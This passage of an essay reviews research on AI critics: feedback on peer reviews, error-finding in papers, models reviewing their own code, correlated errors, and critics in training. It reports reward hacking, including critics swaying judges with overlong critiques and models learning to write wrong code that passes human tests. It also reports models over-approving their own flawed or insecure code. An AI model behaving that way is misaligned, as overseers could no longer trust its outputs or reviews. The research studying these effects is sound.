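The organizers of another large AI conference, ICLR, had an AI criticize the reviews instead of the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system posted private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models.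 The AI pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer revised the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would be eligible for feedback. This produced 22,467 reviews selected for feedback and 22,364 controls. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback. Most of the others were already good enough that the system made no suggestions.

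Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of the controls. The fairest comparison includes every review selected for feedback, because the controls also include reviews that would have needed none. Even if reviewers revised none of the selected reviews that needed no feedback, the revision rate among all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the feedback raised the rate by at least 13 percentage points.

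| Average outcome | Control | Selected for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the review before authors saw it | 7 words | 21 words |
| Length of the authors' reply | 807 words | 855 words |
| Length of the reviewer's answer to that reply | 110 words | 116 words |

Randomization allows us to attribute these differences to the AI. Reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise, and those who revised after feedback later wrote longer answers to authors than those who didn't, 129 words against 115. Someone who compared only these two groups might credit the AI with an effect of the reviewers' own diligence. When feedback is assigned at random, two groups of 22,000 reviews will contain nearly equal shares of conscientious reviewers, experts and good papers. The conference's software also recorded the outcomes for everyone, whereas a survey such as AAAI's covers only people who choose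 to answer.

The evidence that the reviews got better is weaker. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked reviews where the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The result shows that reviewers who follow the advice write clearer reviews, but offering the advice may improve the average review much less. A blind comparison of final reviews drawn at random from both groups would have measured that average effect.

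The feedback had no significant effect on average scores or on acceptance. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of those with none. With about 11,500 papers in the trial, the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.3 to +3.3 points, which rules out a large effect but not a small one. The AI also seldom told reviewers that they had misunderstood the paper, because it could do so only if it quoted a passage proving the mistake. So the trial is strong evidence that AI comments lead people to revise and to write more, but it hardly tested whether a critic can correct their judgement.

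### Errors that authors later admitted

When authors retract or correct a paper because of an error, that is close to official confirmation of the error. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 91 such errors in 83 papers. Like the benchmarks of known software bugs, SPOT counts correct objections to anything else as false alarms.

Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested the tool (PAT) on the 29 faulty equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. PAT found 26 of them (89.7%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model PAT uses, found 16 (55.2%) when asked once. PAT divides the paper into sections, uses more computation on the difficult ones, examines each in depth and merges the results.

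Simply running a model many times would also raise recall, but it would leave people with more complaints to check. In the researchers' example, a model lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. After ten runs, somebody has to read about 100 complaints to find a single critical error. PAT's last stage reduces this burden by removing duplicates and searching the web for invented references and theorems, but it is unclear how well this works because the test results don't include precision.

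In one paper, the single request accepted a false claim about a class of mathematical spaces, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

The best result in the original SPOT study was 21.1%, but its grader was stricter and looked for matching keywords. Google's grader accepted any logically equivalent description, and one of the researchers audited every grade. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the difference in grading. The sample had only 29 errors, so the 95% interval for PAT's recall runs from about 73% to 98%. Corrections and retractions are also public, so some may have appeared in a model's training data or web search results.

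### Errors in papers that nobody had retracted

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measured the precision of a GPT-5-based checker on published papers. The checker looks only for mistakes with a definite answer, such as an invalid step in a proof or a table that contradicts the text. One request asks GPT-5 to list possible mistakes, and a second asks it to remove false alarms. Across 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues, the checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

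The researchers then examined all 316 possible mistakes the checker had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They considered 86 of them (27% of all flags) serious enough to affect results or mislead readers. Another 56% of the flags were minor mistakes, and 17% were false alarms. In an optimal control paper that reviewers had accepted for ICLR 2020, the checker flagged a step in probability theory, and a human reviewer found that the mistake invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

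This is good evidence that critics find naturally occurring flaws in prose, or at least in the mathematics it contains. But the people who confirmed the errors had also built the checker, and they sampled only papers in which it had already flagged a potentially serious mistake, so its precision on other papers could be lower. Some false alarms came from unusual notation, and others from errors in converting the file to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign and the checker reported the resulting formula as wrong. Bianchi and colleagues found such cases fairly easy to recognize from the explanation.

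To estimate recall, they inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

The newest models tested on this kind of task date from the first half of 2026. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found the most, 71, while two commercial reviewing tools found 57 and 30. Together, all the systems found 93. Litvak reports that Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago used a similar method across eight subject areas and recovered at most 71.6% of the errors. These figures depend heavily on how difficult the errors are. The models found nearly all of Litvak's first set, so he replaced it with subtler errors. He did not check every error by hand.

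All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for instance, he had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that they published only the results that worked. A critic can't quote a missing sentence, so it has to know what ought to be there. In the earlier experiments on summaries, models often reported omissions, but they could compare the summary with the original passage.

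GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 and found 52 of the planted errors. Nobody knows how many of the remaining comments were right, because the papers had flaws besides the planted ones and Litvak didn't measure false alarms. An author who spent ten minutes on each of GPT-5.5's comments would need more than eight hours per paper.

### What authors made of criticism before submission

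Authors know their own papers well enough to check most objections, though they may be reluctant to admit a mistake. Google offered authors submitting to two 2026 conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning), one PAT review each before the deadline. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. It used an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an older model than the one in the SPOT test. Reviewers and organizers played no part, so the authors alone decided what to do with the comments.

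| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Would use it again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

Jayaram and colleagues regard the third row as strongly positive. But 92.7% of the STOC respondents found the feedback helpful and only 55.8% thought it mostly factual, so at least 36.9% found it helpful without thinking it mostly factual. That is reasonable for an author, because catching one real error before the deadline can be worth an afternoon spent dismissing bad objections. High helpfulness ratings are therefore weak evidence that a critic is precise.

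The last row is more convincing than the ratings, because these authors accepted the criticism and did substantial work in response. One described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and fixing it required seven or eight pages of new or altered technical content. Satisfied users may have been more likely to answer, but even if no other submission contained such an error, the respondents' answers would imply errors in roughly 270 submissions, or nearly 6% of the total. Nobody independently confirmed the errors, and some authors may have spent the hour on a proof that was merely unclear.

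The trial also has no control group, so the survey can't show whether the final papers contained fewer mistakes than they would have without PAT. The authors might have caught some of these errors themselves in the days or weeks before the deadline.

### When reviewers read the same critique

Reviewers' scores may converge if they all read the same AI critique of a paper. The only direct hint of this comes from a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*. Four people who read the same ChatGPT critique gave scores from 5 to 6, while the original reviewers' scores had ranged from 3 to 8. The critique contained no rating, and only two of the four chose to consult the paper under review. The study suggests that the critique's detailed list of strengths and weaknesses may have moved all four towards a borderline score.

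A simpler explanation is that the researchers picked this paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed so much. A second panel would probably have agreed more closely even without an AI, just as a student chosen for an unusually bad exam result will probably do better next time. Close agreement on a borderline paper is also not very unusual. If each reviewer independently had a 70% chance of giving it a 5 or a 6, all four would do so about 24% of the time.

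So the trial gives some reason to test for narrowing, but it can't show that narrowing happened or how large it would be. The ICLR trial can't show this either, because its AI commented on each reviewer's own draft and never gave several reviewers a common account of the paper. A proper test would take many papers, randomly give some panels a shared critique and others none, and compare the spread of their scores.

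A narrower spread of scores wouldn't necessarily be bad, because human reviewing is noisy. When the NeurIPS conference sent some submissions to two separate committees in 2021, the committees disagreed about acceptance on 23% of them. Random decisions would have produced disagreement on 35%. A critique that draws attention to a real error should make reviewers agree more, but it could also lead them all to miss whatever the critique misses. In this trial the area chair, who made the final decision, rejected the paper, as the conference had.

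### How prose compares with code

On the measures that exist for both, critics do not look clearly worse on papers than on code.

| Measure | Papers and reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 60 to 71% | 42% by ChatGPT in the 2024 experiment with developers |
| Known natural flaws found | 90% of 29 errors in equations and proofs | 31 to 78%, by the best critic in each test |
| Comments confirmed as correct | 83% | About 50% to over 80% in estimates for Sashiko |
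| Suggestions adopted | 17.5% at ICLR | 16.6% in 300 open-source projects |

The models, the difficulty of the flaws and the standards of proof differ in every row, so we can't tell from the table which task is easier. The similar adoption rates are probably a coincidence. The ICLR figure counts advice on how to word a review, and a model decided whether the reviewer had followed it.

The best results for papers also come from the parts that most resemble code. Google's test covered only equations and proofs, and the checker with 83% precision ignored experimental design and novelty. An invalid step in a proof is similar to a bug because a counterexample can show that it is wrong. The AAAI-26 system found only 45% of the planted flaws that concerned a paper's significance, and respondents complained most about its judgement of novelty and importance. The evidence for transfer is therefore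 fairly good for the checkable statements in scientific prose but thin for the rest.

False alarms on sound work can't be compared between code and papers, because hidden tests can identify programs that work but nobody can certify that a paper is free of errors. The checker flagged something in all but 19 of 2,500 papers, but most of its complaints were correct, so even a perfect critic might have flagged nearly as many papers.

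The effect on human verdicts is just as hard to compare, because the decision to accept a paper has no right answer to score people against, as there was in the experiments with fact-checking and contest programs. Researchers could partly solve this problem, though none of these studies did, by planting a fatal error in some papers, randomly giving half of the reviewers an AI critique, and counting how many in each group reject the faulty papers and how many reject the unaltered ones.

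## When the critic and the author are the same model

People wrote most of the papers that the conference critics read. With code, the author is often an AI agent, and the critic may be the same model. Zhong and colleagues found 928 review conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own code.

A model can review its work in the conversation that produced it, where its earlier reasoning and replies are still in the input, or in a fresh context, where it sees the finished work as if someone else had written it. A developer who trusts neither can use another company's model, though that model was probably trained on much of the same text.

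Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that self-critiques became more helpful as models grew. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from it which flaws a model overlooks for the same reason that it made them.

### Codex reviewing Codex

In a comparison from daily use published by OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that the company's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

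They also varied the reviewer's budget, meaning how much computation it could use to review a change, and counted how many known issues from OpenAI's own code it found. It found many of them even on a small budget. But recall was consistently higher on human-written code, and it fell faster on Codex-written code as the budget shrank.

Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is "similarly effective" on human-written and Codex-written code, and that oversight is not being meaningfully weakened. The seven-point gap is modest, but both comparisons point the same way, and the gap could reflect a larger difference in precision. If authors act on 60% of correct comments and 5% of false ones, as in an earlier example, about 87% of the comments on human-written code would be correct, but only 75% of those on Codex-written code, so the share of false alarms would be about twice as large.

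There are also innocent explanations. If Codex makes fewer serious mistakes than people do, a critic that treats both kinds of code the same way will be right less often about Codex's. Engineers may also treat comments differently when they didn't write the code. The 36% is hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no matching figure for human-written pull requests. The other 64% of Codex's pull requests may have been sound, or may have contained bugs that Codex couldn't recognize as either author or critic.

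The test of known issues can't settle this, because an earlier review model had raised the issues and people had then confirmed them. A bug that the earlier model missed can't be in the set, however serious it was. If Codex and OpenAI's review models share a blind spot, the test leaves out the bugs that would reveal it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the set contains only issues people had already identified, and that it can't show whether a reviewer's new findings are right.

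### The 2023 result on self-correction

Doubts about self-critique became widespread after *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The study asked models to answer a question, review their answer and then answer again, with no hint about whether the first answer was right. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

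Earlier papers had reported that self-correction worked, but their experiments used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. Under that rule, even a model that cannot judge its own work will improve. On a set of common-sense questions with five options each, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when Huang and colleagues stopped it at the right answer. Guessing among the remaining options for two more rounds would have brought it to about 88%. Without the stopping rule, its accuracy dropped to 38.1% after one round of revision.

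The study also compared criticism with voting, using nine responses in total for each. When several copies of GPT-3.5 criticized one another's answers to the mathematics problems, accuracy reached 83.0%. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

These models are long obsolete, and companies have since trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether a model fails to correct an error because it can't recognize it or because the error is in its own answer. The test put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's unfinished reply. If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%.

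Across 14 non-reasoning models, the average blind spot was 64.5%. For reasoning models it was small or negative. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Most answers in ordinary training sets contain no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however", while those in reasoning sets contain dozens. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the non-reasoning models' blind spot by 89.3%.

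But Tsui had inserted these errors, and the models could easily recognize many of them. When he presented errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected as someone else's work, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, in which case neither a fresh context nor a more self-critical habit would help.

### What a fresh context changes

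Rating finished code is closer to a critic's job than correcting an answer halfway through. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models write patches for real software issues and rate whether they were correct, then used the projects' tests to check the ratings. When a model rated patches in a fresh context, a patch that passed the tests had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than one that failed. This fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The drop came mainly because models rated bad patches too highly.

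The same pattern appeared with security. In one test, hidden instructions led a model to write insecure code. The model was up to five times as likely to approve that code when the conversation presented it as the model's own earlier work. Simply telling the model that it had written a patch made little difference, usually less than half a point on a ten-point scale. More reasoning did not consistently help. This doesn't necessarily contradict Tsui's result for reasoning models, since a model can be good at backing out of a wrong step and still rate its finished work too highly.

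Critics score far below 99% on real pull requests, so these patches were probably easy to judge, and Khullar and colleagues describe their datasets and prompts as simple. The practical lesson is still easy to follow, because a developer only has to copy the work into a new session. Developers should also test a self-reviewing model on its own output. When models rated patches by other models, presenting those patches in the conversation as the rater's own did little harm, so a test on another model's code would have missed the problem.

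It is less clear how much a fresh context helps with harder errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had the same model review them. He scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision and recall. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not a significant difference. A second review in the original session scored only 21.7%, because it found fewer of the planted errors than the single review and raised slightly more false alarms.

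The first version of that paper claimed a clear advantage for the fresh session. Song withdrew the claim after he found he couldn't verify the records of one run, but the remaining records for Claude are also unverified. The scores are low partly because correct complaints about flaws that hadn't been planted counted as false alarms.

### Coding agents that review their own drafts

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 116 contest problems of medium or high difficulty. One model drafted a program, then a reviewer read the problem and the draft and submitted a final version without running any code.

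| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

The general claim that models can't correct themselves is therefore out of date, at least for code. On review, GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of the 33 problems it had failed, so most of those failures were not due to a lasting misconception. Its first drafts had taken 39 seconds on average, against 86 for Claude's, and Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had done more checking before it answered. Self-critique may help less as models improve, because a model that checks its work carefully before answering leaves fewer errors to find on review.

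The experiment did not test having GPT-5.5 solve each problem a second time without seeing its first draft, so some of the gain may come from extra computation rather than criticism. At least one of Claude's "fixes" only removed formatting that had stopped the grader from reading a program.

Having a different model review the program did not always help. Claude fixed five more of GPT-5.5's programs than GPT-5.5 itself did, but GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's. The reviewer's skill probably explains much of this, since Claude was also the stronger author. The instructions also required the reviewer to submit a program every time, and GPT-5.5 sometimes replaced a working solution with a new one. In assisted evaluation, the critic would only comment, and a person could run the original program before agreeing to a rewrite.

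### Different models with similar mistakes

If two reviewers miss different errors, using both should catch more. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song extended his experiment to models from other companies. Together, two Claude reviews from fresh sessions found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7%. On average, two Claude sessions both found about 52% of the errors that either one found. When the second reviewer was another company's model, this overlap was between 37 and 46%.

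Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors in nearly the same material, not significantly fewer than the mixed pair found. The mixed pair may therefore have done well because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because the two models differed. The scoring may also have been unfair to Claude, because an automatic matcher compared each comment with a Korean description of the error, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the run behind the main result were in English.

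A more basic limitation is that Claude planted the errors itself. It was told to introduce them and recorded the correct answers, so Song's test can't contain the errors that matter most here, those the author confidently believes are correct.

Evidence about such errors comes mostly from quizzes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what we would expect by chance. The basic calculation is

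similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, we expect both to be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for a total agreement of 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, that is 9 points above the expected level, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The measure that Goel and colleagues use also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how confident it is.

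They then had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers by a small model from its own family as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama scored 51% and the small model 41%.

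A judge can show this kind of favouritism without recognizing that an answer came from a related model. Without an answer key, it has to rely on what it has learned, so it will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, even if another model wrote it. Excluding a model from judging its own work therefore removes only part of the problem. Goel and colleagues caution that their results are correlations and don't prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

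In a comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. If it continues, using a second model as the critic will help less as people come to depend on it more.

More recent results suggest that shared errors persist. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. The vote is weaker evidence of shared errors, because a vote that includes poor models may score below the best model even if their errors are unrelated. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models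 shared some confident mistakes on difficult science questions, but it compared them on only 46 questions.

All these tests offer a few fixed options, one of which may be an especially attractive mistake. A program can go wrong in many more ways, so the overlap in mistakes could be smaller for code. None of these studies measured what share of a model's natural bugs another model, or a fresh copy of the model that wrote the code, would miss.

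### How a shared misconception limits repeated review

Suppose a program contains 100 bugs and a critic catches 60% of them regardless of cause, leaving 40. If a second, independent critic catches 60% of those, 16 remain.

Now suppose that 30 of the bugs stem from a misconception that the critic shares with the author. The critic can't catch those. It catches 60% of the other 70, which is 42, and leaves 58. A second pass catches 60% of the 28 that it could still recognize, and about 41 remain. In general, if N is the number of bugs, S the number that stem from the shared misconception, r the recall on the rest and n the number of passes, then

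bugs left = S + (N − S) × (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Passes | Bugs left by independent critics | Bugs left by critics that share the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 58 |
| 2 | 16 | 41 |
| 3 | 6 | 34 |

More passes bring the last column closer to 30 but never below it. The table overstates how well both kinds of critic do, because it assumes each pass is an independent chance to catch any bug the critic can recognize. In practice, some of those bugs will be hard to catch on every pass.

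The critics' results would not reveal the problem. Each pass would find 42 bugs, with about 25 in common, so the earlier section's method for estimating the total from two separate searches would give 42 × 42 / 25.2 = 70. That estimate would leave out the 30 shared bugs, which both passes would miss. The person in charge would see two critics that largely agreed and a total that seemed to confirm they had found most of the bugs.

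### What tests and outside information change

Running a test can reveal a bug that the model would miss when reading the code. Suppose a model uses Python's built-in `round` function in a billing program, on the mistaken assumption that it rounds 2.5 up to 3. Python actually rounds 2.5 to 2, because it rounds ties to the nearest even number. A critic with the same assumption will find nothing wrong when it reads the code. But if it writes and runs a test that expects 2.5 to round to 3, the test will fail. This works even if the critic never suspected the rounding rule, as long as it tests a case that depends on it.

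This works because the result comes from Python, not from the model. It doesn't work if the mistake is about what the customer wanted. If the author and the critic both assume that a discount applies after tax when the contract says before, the critic will write tests for the wrong total and the program will pass them. Someone has to supply the contract, or a test written by a person who has read it.

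In the example with 100 bugs, suppose that such outside tests catch 60% of the bugs regardless of their cause. Running them after one pass by the critic that shares the misconception would leave about 23 bugs, compared with 41 after a second pass by the same critic. Good tests take work to write and still miss some bugs, but not necessarily the same ones the model misses.

Huang and colleagues' stopping rule is an extreme case of outside information, since the model learned from it whether its answer was right. Real projects rarely have such complete information. A failing test provides less, but the reader can check it without trusting the critic.

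Missing information can also look like a shared blind spot. In Dong's audit, most of the defective programs that every model missed seem to have had instructions that left out what the hidden tests required. Another model would probably have missed these defects too, but clearer instructions might have exposed them.

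## Whether finding more flaws leads to better code and better models

Most studies of critics stop once the critic has reported a flaw or a person has agreed with it. The fourth condition is that finding the flaw then leads to better code or a better model. A developer may fix the bug before the code ships, or a rater may give the answer a lower score, so that a model trained on the ratings makes fewer such mistakes. Researchers have rarely tested whether either happens.

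### The missing training experiment

The ideal test would compare code from two models, one trained on critic-assisted ratings and one on unassisted ratings, but McAleese and colleagues considered it too expensive. They would also have liked a separate run for each balance between bugs caught and false alarms. CriticGPT has four length settings, so this would take five rounds of rating and training, including one without the critic. None of the later studies covered here has made the comparison with human raters.

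A critic could make ratings more accurate but the trained model worse if it also adds a consistent bias, as McAleese and colleagues feared. Suppose that contractors working alone get 20% of their ratings wrong, at random. A reward model trained on thousands of these ratings will still learn to prefer correct programs, because random errors largely cancel out. Now suppose that a critic cuts the errors to 10%, but nearly all of those that remain come from one habit, such as treating every missing input check as a serious bug. The reward model can learn this habit, and a model trained against it will fill its programs with pointless checks. Measuring only the accuracy of the ratings would not reveal this problem.

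### Training against a model's verdicts

The closest study to the missing experiment uses a weak model in place of the human rater. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model at Google DeepMind to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The reward came from a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged whether each final answer was correct without seeing the answer key. In one version, the judge read only the solution. In the other, it also read a short critique arguing against the solution, written by the model being trained.

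The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six accepted it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure what the training had achieved.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). After the peak, with the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept (reward hacking). With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and accuracy held up. This matters more than the narrower gap, because developers can't see when accuracy peaks on work without an answer key and need a method that doesn't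 get worse if they train for too long.

This is the best evidence here that criticism can improve a trained model, because the answer key is independent of both the critic and the judge. But the same model solved the problems and criticized the solutions, so practice at criticism may have made it better at solving problems, regardless of whether the critic helped the judge. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter in the version with the critic to keep training stable, and slower learning may have delayed the reward hacking. Finally, a language model may have different weaknesses as a judge than a tired human contractor.

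The critic could hack the judge too. It received the same reward for persuading the judge that a correct solution was wrong as for exposing a wrong one. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because longer critiques swayed the judge. The researchers fixed this by penalizing critiques over a set limit of at most 150 words, though they acknowledge that this leaves too little room for some arguments. They think such training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge by default. They also report that Wells and colleagues, in a concurrent study with a similar set-up, found that the solver's accuracy rose while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

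In several studies of code, the critic writes tests, which avoids relying on a judge that can be persuaded. *RLAC* (2025) trained a code-writing model against such a critic and measured the results on five public coding benchmarks. When the critic stayed fixed, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, and the model improved by 0.6%. When the critic kept learning alongside the model, that share stayed above 39% and the model improved by 1.8%.

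The fixed critic's detection rate more likely fell because the model had learned what that critic overlooked than because its programs had fewer errors left to find. The model with the adapting critic improved more, yet its critic still found errors at nearly the original rate. *ExecuCritic* also trains its critic on the coding model's changing output, so that the critic learns to recognize the model's current mistakes.

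Two experiments suggest that better critics produce better models. *ATGen* (2025) trained the same small code-writing model with rewards from three different test-writing models. The results on two sets of programming problems were clearly better when the rewards came from the test-writing model that had been trained against an adversary. In *CriticSearch* (2025), a critic rewarded the individual steps of a model that answers questions by searching, and a larger critic led to higher average scores on four sets of questions. Larger critics' judgements of the steps also matched human judgements more closely.

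All of these gains come from tasks with checkable answers, because researchers need the answers to measure a gain. The gains support the fourth condition for critics that supply rewards directly. They don't show whether a critic that advises a human rater has the same effect, since the rater may ignore good advice or accept bad advice.

### Why OpenAI doesn't train with the reviewer it ships

Some arithmetic shows why Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive checker in training but not in the reviewer that comments on engineers' work. If r is the share of faulty programs that a checker flags and f the share of correct ones, correct programs pass 1 − f of the time and faulty ones 1 − r, so

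advantage of writing a correct program = (1 − f) − (1 − r) = r − f.

Suppose a sensitive checker flags 90% of faulty programs and 30% of correct ones, while a cautious checker flags 50% and 5%. Correct programs pass the sensitive checker 60 percentage points more often than faulty ones, compared with 45 points for the cautious checker, so a model learns more from the sensitive one. But the cautious checker is more useful to a human reader. If one change in ten is faulty, 53% of the changes it flags are faulty, compared with only 25% for the sensitive checker.

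This works only if the false alarms are spread randomly across correct programs. If they occur mainly in programs written in a certain style, the model can get more reward by avoiding that style, just as it would with biased human ratings. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator optimized too strongly for its reward may write overly cautious or stylized code, which would frustrate users and make later review less effective. They don't report how often this happens.

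In training, the checker can also have extra information about the task and enforce the instructions exactly. The shipped reviewer gets an engineer's change with an incomplete description and has to avoid overconfident assumptions about what the engineer meant. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that one checker for both jobs could fail at both.

Keeping the two apart also reduces the risk that the generator learns to get flawed code past the reviewer. If it did, a clean review would be weak evidence that the code is sound. Some risk remains because the generator and the reviewer are still the same underlying model.

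### When the reward shares the rater's weaknesses

Wen and colleagues, the source of the earlier figures on how often people pass wrong work, tested what happens when the reward can be fooled in the same way as a human. In a pilot, students judging programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each, so the researchers rewarded a small coding model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. For reading questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions. People then judged outputs from before and after training.

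| Task and reward | Human judgements wrong before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% |

The last figure is worse than chance. Students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs after it was trained, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the student's tests, and their code tended to be more tangled, which made the error harder to find by reading. When the researchers trained the model on true correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

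These results are old, and some of them are doubtful. The critique on ICLR Blogposts undermined the reading experiments. It also found that the training set-up for the programming experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may by itself have favoured dense, unreadable code. The critique doesn't include a rerun of the programming experiment with these faults fixed, so we don't know how much of the rise would remain.

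Wen and colleagues call for tests of whether critics and other aids help people with misleading errors like these. They note that Saunders and colleagues tried critics on deliberately misleading summaries, but that most work on such aids lacks a comparable test. No study covered here has given people a critic while they judged the output of a model that had learned to win their approval. Researchers could do this without training a new model, by having people judge outputs from before and after training and giving half of the judges a critic. That would show whether a critic can expose such errors once the model has learned to make them. Finding out whether a critic would have prevented them would require the expensive experiment of training a model with the critic in the rating process from the start.

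### Bugs that get past review

The outcome to measure for shipped code is how many defects remain after review. OpenAI has claimed an improvement without giving numbers. Trębacz and colleagues write that they have seen fewer merged pull requests that later needed bug fixes, and that this is consistent with the reviewer catching bugs that would otherwise have escaped. The decrease is equally consistent with better code-writing models, which OpenAI's engineers were adopting in the same period.

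*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
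| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, and the company used AI review to make up much of the difference. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change still fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature.

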